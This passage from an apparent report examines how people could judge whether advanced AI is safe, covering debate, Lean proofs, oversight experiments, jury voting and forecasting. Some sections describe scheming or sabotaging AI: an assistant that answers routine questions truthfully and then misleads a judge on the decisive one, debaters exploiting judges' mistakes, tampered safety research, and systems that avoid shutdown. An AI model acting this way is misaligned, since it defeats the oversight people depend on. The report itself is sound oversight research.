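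Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it treats a person's judgement as a black box that takes questions and returns answers. To make debate work for more problems, researchers will therefore have to use information about how people reach their judgements.

All these proofs also assume that the person's answers are correct. This is a serious gap for an overall safety assessment. Suppose the 66 papers all rely on the same false theory of how language models behave. Bob could pick any of them and point this out, but a judge who believes the theory would still call the paper correct. More debates wouldn't help, because the judge would make the same mistake each time. Training debaters to win could make this worse by teaching them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

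### Proofs that a computer checks

Software can do all the checking if someone writes the argument as a formal proof. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, a small core program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. It applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof or how tedious the calculation is.

The proof checker Lean would have caught some of the errors that specialists spent two days looking for in June. When OpenAI's model cited a theorem it had invented, Lean would have stopped at that line because it had no such theorem. An author could add the missing theorem as an axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Lean would also have prevented the model from using a result about almost every starting point as though it held for every one.

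The person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and small slips can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Without the word "positive", the claim is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are treated as natural numbers (whole numbers that can't be negative), which can surprise a reader who expects −2. And if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the proof checker will accept a proof of any conclusion. The person therefore has to read the statement, its assumptions and any new definitions, but not the proof.

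Proofs that a computer can check can save reviewers a great deal of time. Many of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs. If all the unverified ones had them, and a specialist needed two hours to compare each formal statement with the claim in the manuscript, the work would take about 90 days instead of more than 550. Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important, so mathematicians would still have to judge that themselves.

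### Why nobody can state "this system is safe" in Lean

A formal safety proof would need an exact description of the system, the situations it might face and the outcomes that count as harm. The system is the easiest of these to describe, because a trained network is a long list of numbers and a rule for using them. Harm is harder to define, because the same paragraph about how a poison works may help a doctor or a murderer, and the system's words are identical in both cases. Defining harm by its consequences would require a mathematical model of the people who read those words and what they do next.

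Narrower statements have a related problem. A proof that the system never prints the launch code would still allow it to print the code backwards, give half of it to each of two users, or write a program that prints it. Someone could add a rule against each trick they thought of, but the proof would then cover only those tricks.

Scheming is even harder to define, because nobody knows how to express a hidden aim in terms of a network's numbers. A person could write a proxy for alignment in Lean, such as a test of honesty, and might prove that a system satisfies it. But they would then have to judge how much the proxy reveals about the system's aims, which is the same fuzzy judgement as before.

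Machine-checked proof is more promising for safeguards, which people design and can describe exactly. For example, engineers could try to prove that the software isolating a system never opens a network connection. The proof would hold only if the hardware behaved as they assumed, and it wouldn't cover an employee who reads the system's output and follows instructions in it.

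## Did human judges do better when AI helped them?

The proofs about debate assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly, so they don't show how well real people would do. Researchers have tested this, but they can only score a judge on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Nobody knows the answer to "is this AGI safe?", so they have used exam questions, short stories, scientific claims and court files instead.

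### Scoring non-experts against experts

Most of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts, who can't do the task reliably alone, and that of experts, who can judge the results. The non-experts use some method to try to get good answers from the model, which makes mistakes. The experts don't help them and only mark the answers at the end.

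In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or textbook. Doctors then check the advice. The non-experts are in much the same position as the future judges of an AGI, except that the doctors can find out when they were wrong.

A method of helping non-experts succeeds to the extent that it closes the gap between them and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still measures success this way, by comparing a model's behavior under a non-expert's supervision with its behavior under an expert's.

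Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early version with multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The others were about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to answer these, although reading a story takes at least fifteen. They could chat freely with an AI assistant.

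| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap to the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the stories. They also did about ten points better than the model alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation each time, to check whether the model's answers were consistent. For the stories, they asked it for quotations they could look up.

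The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues recruited two groups of five but excluded one person from each group who had scored so well unaided that the model could help them little. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, but people judging an AGI would not.

Bowman and colleagues didn't think their results justified using the method where the stakes are high. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. The researchers combined the four participants' answers to each exam question by a vote weighted by confidence. Even when the combined answer had a confidence of 99%, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

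### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Early experiments on debate used the same collection of stories. The debaters knew the story, and the judge, who had not read all of it, chose between two answers based on the debaters' arguments and quotations.

The first experiments showed no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a story write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate. The same team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but judges still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

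Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. When people played the debaters and advisers, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). The better half of the judges each scored at least 90% on the human debates.

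When AI models argued instead, debate lost its advantage: judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. The AI debaters gave judges less than half as many quotations as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted was repeated. The AI advisers were also poor at arguing for wrong answers, which made the judge's task in consultancy easier. Consultancy can therefore look safer than it is when the adviser is bad at defending wrong answers.

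By 2024, models had become better at arguing. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that people answered questions about a story correctly 88% of the time after reading AI debates, compared with 60% when they had neither the debate nor the story. Training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as debate's supporters had hoped.

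Some of these gains came from hiding the story from the judge, because debaters could quote passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see. Elasky and colleagues note in their review of this work that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that AI judges with nothing hidden from them didn't consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

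Judges of an AGI would face both situations. They couldn't read every log from a model's training, so a debater that pointed to the one suspicious line would help them a great deal. But quoting an experiment they had all read wouldn't settle a dispute about its relevance.

### Judges who already had an opinion

Most people who assess the safety of an AI system already have an opinion, unlike judges of a story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered before and after a debate or a consultancy, with GPT-4o as debater or adviser. Each condition had 448 sessions.

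| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptics | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptics | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was large only for people with mainstream views, because consulting a single adviser made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage at 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

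The consultancy sessions also show how easily one confident adviser can mislead a person. Judges who were initially wrong changed their minds 75% of the time when an adviser opposed them, but judges who were initially right also gave up the correct answer 51% of the time. Because most judges were right to begin with, the advisers who opposed them changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

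### Ten topics that few people know about

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest recent experiment of this kind, with 507 human participants. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and exascale computers. For each subject, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair.

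For one topic, participants first said whether they thought humans had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and gave up after concluding that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false statement.

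After choosing, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others had a consultancy session in which Opus 4.5 argued for one statement and answered their questions. Each person judged only one topic, so they couldn't learn from earlier debates. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of people whose general belief was right and people whose general belief was wrong.

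Of the 92 people who judged a debate in the main condition, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028, after correcting for the number of tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Converting the percentages into people makes the difference between the methods clearer:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then changed to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
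| Right at first, then changed to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Judges changed their minds more often in a consultancy than in a debate, but they switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. After a debate, judges who were wrong were three times as likely to switch as those who were right. This is good evidence that something in the debates helped judges find the truth, because judges who just became unsure and guessed again would have switched at similar rates whether they had been right or wrong.

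Consultancy also raised people's average confidence more (from 57 to 73) than debate did (from 58 to 68). A judge who talks to a single persuasive adviser may therefore become more certain without becoming more accurate.

### How good is 57.6%?

The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, because with only 92 judges the margin of error is about ten points either way. The gain of 16 points is large partly because the group started well below 50%. Nearly half of the judges had the wrong general belief, and only a fifth of those picked the right statement at first.

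A larger sample gives a steadier estimate. Two other groups also read a debate on the question they had to answer and gave their own verdicts before discussing it with others. If we add them in, 324 people improved from about 48% to about 59%. That is clearly better than a coin, but the gain is ten points and not sixteen. (Carro and colleagues got a somewhat higher score by combining judges' votes, while discussion added almost nothing.)

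Even this would be a very weak check for a safety decision. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 57.6% of safe systems and 57.6% of unsafe ones. The judge's acceptance of a system lowers the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of only about 1.4, compared with 4.75 for the judge in the example at the start of this report. If half of the systems are unsafe, 42% of those the judge accepts will still be unsafe.

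People were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group discussion conditions, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75.0% of the judgements made with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 28% of the total. An organisation could act only on confident judgements and investigate the rest further, but a quarter of the judgements it acted on would still be wrong.

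Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate about one statement helped people answer a question about a different statement on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about the 1970s ban had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy among the 89 participants rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, and the researchers conclude that the benefit transfers to related questions.

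This experiment provides only thin evidence that debate teaches people something general, though it might well do so. The questions before and after the debate were different, so the researchers compared the final score with chance, and the corrected p-value was 1.0. They also point out that the final score was almost the same as in the main condition, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

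The materials have weaknesses too. No specialist in the ten subjects checked the statements. One general belief counted as correct is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on what one calls an organ. Anyone who knew the relevant fact could also answer a question at once, whereas judging whether a system is scheming requires much more reasoning. Nobody had trained these debaters to beat human judges, so they were probably less misleading than trained debaters could be.

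### AI models in the judge's seat

If people can't judge every decision, developers may want weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, which made more than 75,000 judgements. The table shows results for six models that judged without being told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
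|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate clearly made one of these models more accurate and another much less accurate. Nearly all the models were more accurate than the human judges, both before and after the debate. Their training data probably included most of the facts already, so the arguments could add little and could lead the models to change correct answers to wrong ones.

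Carro and colleagues also told models to start from a general belief about each topic, which was false half the time. This lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60.1% and GPT-4o's to 60.9%, but did not significantly change the accuracy of the other three leading models. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions.

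Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. Models they told to imitate their human participants reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people. The two studies disagree, which is a good reason not to assume that a method that helps people will also help an AI judge, or the reverse.

### Law students checking court files

A judge in these experiments has to rely on arguments from an AI system that may be lying. In most workplaces, people get simpler AI help, such as a recommendation from a system designed to give the right answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this simpler help on work that resembles checking a safety case, because the reviewer has to decide whether a long file of documents meets a list of requirements.

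If someone who is sued never responds, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the side that sued. In Los Angeles, court staff check requests for these judgments from companies that buy old debts. They have an average of four minutes to check each file, which is about 55 pages long. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 of these requests and found that the court had granted six it should have refused because of serious defects.

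Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes to review each file. In half of the 408 reviews, the student also saw an AI assistant's verdict on each of seven requirements, with quotations from the file and links to the quoted pages. The assistant made students 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
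|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The students gained most when they had to search many pages for a fact. Leike's principle about checking fits this kind of task best, because confirming a date on a highlighted line is much quicker than finding the date.

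The study also gives some evidence on false acceptance. In each condition, 11 reviews were of files with defects serious enough for the court to refuse the request. Students alone refused eight of them, and students with the assistant refused nine. In another 18 reviews, the company had asked for more money than its own complaint supported, and the assistant raised the number that students caught from 11 to 17. There were too few reviews to conclude much about the most serious errors.

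The unaided students also did better than the court had, probably because they had a checklist and more than twice as much time. Organisations that want more reliable judges could provide both without AI.

### When a person and an AI beat either one alone

Worledge and colleagues found that students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate than students alone but only about one point more accurate than the assistant alone, and the second difference was not statistically significant. So AI help can make a person much more accurate even when the person adds little to what the AI would achieve alone.

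Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) covered 106 experiments. People with AI help generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also fell short of the better one alone on tasks that involved making decisions, as judging safety does, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

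Adding a human reviewer can make an AI's decisions less accurate. Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 mistakes. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers, the team gains 40 correct answers but loses 45, ending up with 895. If the reviewer wrongly overrules only 2%, the team gets 922. The team does better than the AI alone only if the reviewer can tell fairly well when the AI is wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI overall, but they need to know something it doesn't or make different mistakes.

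Bowman's participants did this by comparing the model's answers with each other and with the text. The law students sometimes managed it too, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

### Over-reliance

People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call over-reliance: they accept wrong advice when they would have been right on their own. Worledge and colleagues measured this by looking at the cases where the assistant was wrong. On most requirements, a few more students got these cases wrong with the assistant than without it. The students still did better overall with the assistant because it was right much more often than it was wrong.

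Having an AI explain its answer doesn't necessarily help. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, who found that simple explanations made people trust an AI too much, which made the human-AI team less accurate. Teams also did worse when people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two experiments on human judges, also found it hard to give useful help to people who can see the output of an AI that is usually but not always right.

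Worledge and colleagues drew on research suggesting that people rely on AI more sensibly when they can check its answer against evidence than when they read an account of its reasoning. They designed their assistant to find quotations in the file before writing a recommendation, and to discard any that weren't there. This removes invented quotations, but it wouldn't reveal that the assistant had misinterpreted a real one or left out an important page.

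Over-reliance is more dangerous when the assistant may be misaligned. The court assistant's mistakes were accidents spread over seven requirements, and a student who trusted it too much lost a few points of accuracy. A scheming assistant could answer every routine question correctly, then mislead the judge on the one that decided whether a system was released. Its record would give the judge good reason to trust that wrong answer, and the error would hardly change an average accuracy score.

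Debate is meant to deal with this by giving a second system a reason to object, and in Rahman's and Carro's experiments it kept many judges who were right from being talked out of their answers. But both teams asked about facts that somebody could look up. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) used material much closer to what a safety judge would have to assess in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. They found that people with AI help could barely tell tampered safety research from honest work, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

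## Do groups of judges do better than single judges?

A judge who is right only slightly more often than chance may still be useful as one of many. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. It applies when an odd number of judges vote on a yes-or-no question and each is independently right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

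For n judges who are each right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time, exactly four are right 29.0% of the time, five 26.1%, six 13.1% and all seven 2.8%. The majority is therefore right 71% of the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

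The theorem depends heavily on the judges being independent. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on three questions in five, but only 30% of the time on the other two because all the judges share a false assumption. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Judges | Majority right, each right 60% | Majority right, each right 40% | Majority right, 60% on average with a shared assumption |
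|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% | 63% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 60% |

When the judges share the assumption, a group of 101 is no more accurate than a single judge, because it is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the others. A group of seven does slightly better than either. In 2014, the biologists Albert Kao and Iain Couzin similarly showed that small groups often decide best when their members rely partly on the same information.

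Voting can also reduce false acceptance. If seven independent judges each accept 20% of unsafe systems, a majority of them accepts 3.3%. But if half of each judge's mistakes come from a flaw that fools every judge, as with the correlated safety tests, the majority accepts about 10.4%. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a system would only lower that to about 10%. It would also block 30% of safe systems if each judge independently accepts 95% of them.

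### General collective intelligence

In *A Model for General Collective Intelligence*, Williams describes a hypothetical platform that would go far beyond voting by combining people into one virtual mind with a single thread of reasoning. He argues that existing tools for group decisions each help with a narrow kind of problem, while general collective intelligence (GCI) would help with any problem.

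Someone would put a question to the platform. Each member, or a software agent acting for them, would check whether they had any information or reasoning that could help, including ideas from other fields. The platform would find incentives for people to take part, give each step to whoever was best at it, compare the proposed solutions and return the best one. Members would communicate through a shared model of concepts, so that they could use one another's reasoning without misunderstanding it.

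Williams, in *Defining and Quantifying an Exponential Increase in General Problem-Solving Ability Within Groups*, estimates how intelligent such a platform could be. He treats an IQ of 100 as the ability to cover 100 units of concept space in a given time. He then assumes that each person shares a quarter of their ideas with a quarter of other people, and multiplies:

100 × 7.5 billion people × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 421 billion units

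He concludes that a platform that could cover everyone's concepts in the time one person takes to cover their own would have a collective intelligence of 421 billion on the same scale.

Doubling the number of people only doubles the calculation's answer, so it doesn't show exponential growth. The calculation also counts the concepts people hold between them, which would be the same if they never spoke. The platform's speed is an assumption, and Williams acknowledges that changing it could alter the result by orders of magnitude. He expects the platform to cover the whole space mainly because a working mind must be able to reach all of its own concepts reliably. That may be a reasonable requirement for the platform, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build one that meets it.

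In *Does Creating an Artificial General Intelligence Require General Collective Intelligence*, Williams gives three conditions for a group to be able to solve a problem too complex for any member. The problem must split into parts that individuals can solve, the group's platform must generalise those parts so that people can reuse solutions they are already working on, and there must be more people than parts. The first condition resembles the assumption behind iterated amplification and faces the same difficulty, which is that some parts of a safety assessment stay hard however finely people divide the work.

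Williams claims that people can't model all of an AGI's behaviour, and he has several other reasons for thinking they can't reliably assure its safety without GCI. People might deter an AGI from unsafe behaviour by making it solve a hard problem first, or reward it with something it can't get elsewhere. But an AGI might solve any problem people could devise, so he thinks only a more intelligent collective could set one it couldn't solve. He also thinks teaching an AGI wisdom is too complex for people to do alone, and that using another AGI to do it would be unsafe unless that AGI was already safe.

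His other main argument is that ordinary groups' decisions about what counts as safe will tend to serve leaders who already have an audience. He expects these groups to agree more easily on emotional appeals than on careful reasoning, which favours such leaders. His model for doing better is the living body, in which many cells constrain one another without a central controller.

The worry about power is reasonable, since AI developers make most of the decisions about their own systems. But independent evaluators or regulators could address it without a vast collective mind. The comparison with bodies is less reassuring than Williams suggests, because cancer occurs when cells escape the body's constraints. The platform would also rely on software agents that reason on people's behalf, so someone would have to judge whether those agents were safe.

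Williams offers little evidence that the platform would work. He has published models and conceptual case studies of its use in fields such as agriculture and health care, but none reports an experiment in which a group using the platform solved problems better than another group. In 2020 he wrote that all the literature on GCI referred to his own papers and preprints, so there was no independent test then. A forum post, *how to launch an experiment in the effective altruism* community, asked how to run a survey that could begin to validate the idea. It gave no results, and argued that groups may need GCI before they can see why to build it.

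*Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall* presents a later version called decentralized collective intelligence. It acknowledges that the ideas are "inherently conceptual" and criticizes funders for wanting proof that only large pilots could provide. But researchers could start with a small test, in which they give twenty groups a prototype and another twenty an ordinary chat program, and see which groups solve more problems. Psychologists already have tests for comparing groups like this.

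### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and four colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources.

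Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor explained 43% of the variation in their scores, and groups with more of this "collective intelligence" later played checkers better against a computer (a correlation of 0.52). The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because a factor would explain 20% even if the five tasks were completely unrelated, and the average correlation of 0.28 between them is enough to raise that to about 42% ((1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5).

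Across both studies, collective intelligence had only a weak correlation with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of its most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with how well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41). If these links are causal, an organisation might improve a panel of judges by changing how they talk to one another, which would be far easier than making them more intelligent. But the researchers only observed these differences, so good groups may instead share the conversation because everyone has something useful to say.

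Other researchers dispute both the single factor and its independence from members' intelligence. In *High-performing teams* (2024), Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. Individual and collective intelligence both correlated moderately with the groups' marks on university assignments. They also describe experiments by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups.

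The largest body of supporting evidence is a meta-analysis of 1,356 groups by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others, which again finds a single factor, explaining 44% of the variation. However, Rowe and colleagues point out that it includes only the team's own 22 studies and omits other researchers' tests, most of which gave different results. They also cite a review that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles. On badly structured tasks, which a safety assessment more closely resembles, groups that were good at one task were not consistently good at the others.

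### Forecasting teams and averages

Forecasting tournaments are better evidence about safety judges, because they measure how accurately groups estimate probabilities. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, working in a team made forecasters more accurate. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Team members could share news and question one another's reasoning, and they learned from regular scores.

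Averaging can improve forecasts even if people never talk. If n judges make independent errors around a shared bias, the expected squared error of their average is

bias² + variance / n

The judges whose shared optimistic assumption led them to put a 40% risk at 30% on average each had an expected squared error of 200. Averaging the estimates of ten such judges cuts this error to 110, and averaging a thousand cuts it to about 100, but adding more judges can't reduce it below 100.

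The tournament's winning team gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then moved the weighted average closer to 0% or 100%. Moving the average makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If three forecasters start from even odds and each finds a separate reason to put an event at 70%, Bayes' rule combines their evidence into a probability of about 93%. If all three have read the same article, the right answer is still 70%. Organisers can learn how far to move an average from hundreds of past questions, but safety judges have no such record. Treating shared evidence as independent would make them badly overconfident.

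### Markets on whether a finding will replicate

Prediction markets also combine people's opinions, and researchers have used them to forecast whether published scientific results would replicate when a new team repeated the study. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the result replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance that it will.

In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues combined four such projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences, of which about half replicated. The markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Peer reviewers had accepted all of these papers, so the market prices reflected information that journals had missed or ignored. Most of that information seems to have come from asking many researchers rather than from trading, since the correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for prices and 0.56 for the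 average answers to a simple survey.

Traders could still be too trusting. In the project on economics experiments, they gave the 18 findings an average chance of about 75% of replicating, but only 61% did. Eighteen is a small sample, but too much trust is the more worrying error when judging safety.

A market also needs an outcome that settles the bets. Researchers can settle a bet on a psychology finding by repeating the experiment within months, but nobody knows how to establish that a model is not scheming, and a contract on a global catastrophe couldn't pay the traders who predicted it. A company could instead ask its staff to bet on narrower events, such as whether outside testers will find a serious flaw within ninety days. That might reveal doubts that employees don't like to raise in meetings, though people who could influence the outcome would have to stay out of the market.

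### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Some groups still disagree after long discussion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to spend several months estimating the risks to humanity and trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

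The institute ran a smaller follow-up project in 2023 to find out why people disagreed. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on reading and structured argument. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive this century, and by the end each could describe the other's views fairly well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their estimates closer. The best one was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the disagreement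 was about how the world usually works, including how quickly it changes and how well people respond to danger.

Averaging doesn't settle such a dispute, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Forecasters often prefer to average the odds geometrically, which gives about 1.7%. If a company would release a system at a 2% risk but not at 10%, its choice of formula would determine whether it released the system.

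### Votes and discussions after an AI debate

Carro and colleagues tested groups using their debates about unfamiliar scientific questions with known answers. Some participants judged a debate alone. Others discussed it for three to ten minutes in a small group, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to speak. The researchers later combined people's individual answers into votes, either counting everyone equally or giving more weight to more confident people.

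Weighted voting did best, with 45.8% of group answers correct before the debate and 65.3% afterwards (p = .028). Both figures are for groups, so the rise shows the effect of the debate. Comparing groups with their individual members would show the effect of voting more clearly. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups formed from 219 people, about three per group.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
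|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 47.5% | 60.7% |
| Majority of three, by the jury theorem | 46% | 66% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The results resemble Condorcet's prediction. Voting slightly lowered accuracy before the debate, when individuals were wrong slightly more often than right, and slightly raised it afterward, when they were right more often than wrong. The gain was two to five percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about eleven points for 72 groups. Weighted voting produced the right answer in 47 groups and simple voting in 45, too small a difference to prefer one to the other.

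Discussion did not make people more accurate. Of the people who discussed a debate, 63.0% were right just before the discussion and 62.2% just after. In another condition, people discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, which could easily be chance.

### When the judges are copies of one another

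The same team also ran panels of three or seven AI judges. In the uniform panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and the others from a false one, so that one group had one more judge than the other. After reading the debate, the judges discussed it for three rounds.

Judges in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In the uniform panels of three, 25.8% of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 17.7% of wrong minority judges adopted the correct one. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This happened even though the correct judges were more confident on average. However, the difference in how often judges gave in was not statistically significant in an analysis of three-judge panels that allowed for confidence (p = .22).

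Requiring uniform panels of three to reach a consensus made them less accurate, with accuracy falling from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Nearly all of the drop came from panels where most judges had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. An organisation that wants a panel to sign a joint statement should therefore record each judge's own verdict first.

Carro and colleagues then built diverse panels from five different models, and gave the judges different backgrounds to imitate. Now wrong minority judges were more likely to be corrected than correct ones were to give in:

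| | Correct minority judges who gave in | Wrong minority judges who were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The change was statistically significant only for panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform ones fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. We can't tell whether the mix of models or the mix of backgrounds was responsible, because the diverse panels varied both. Some of the added models were also already more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4, so the diverse panels had better judges as well as more varied ones.

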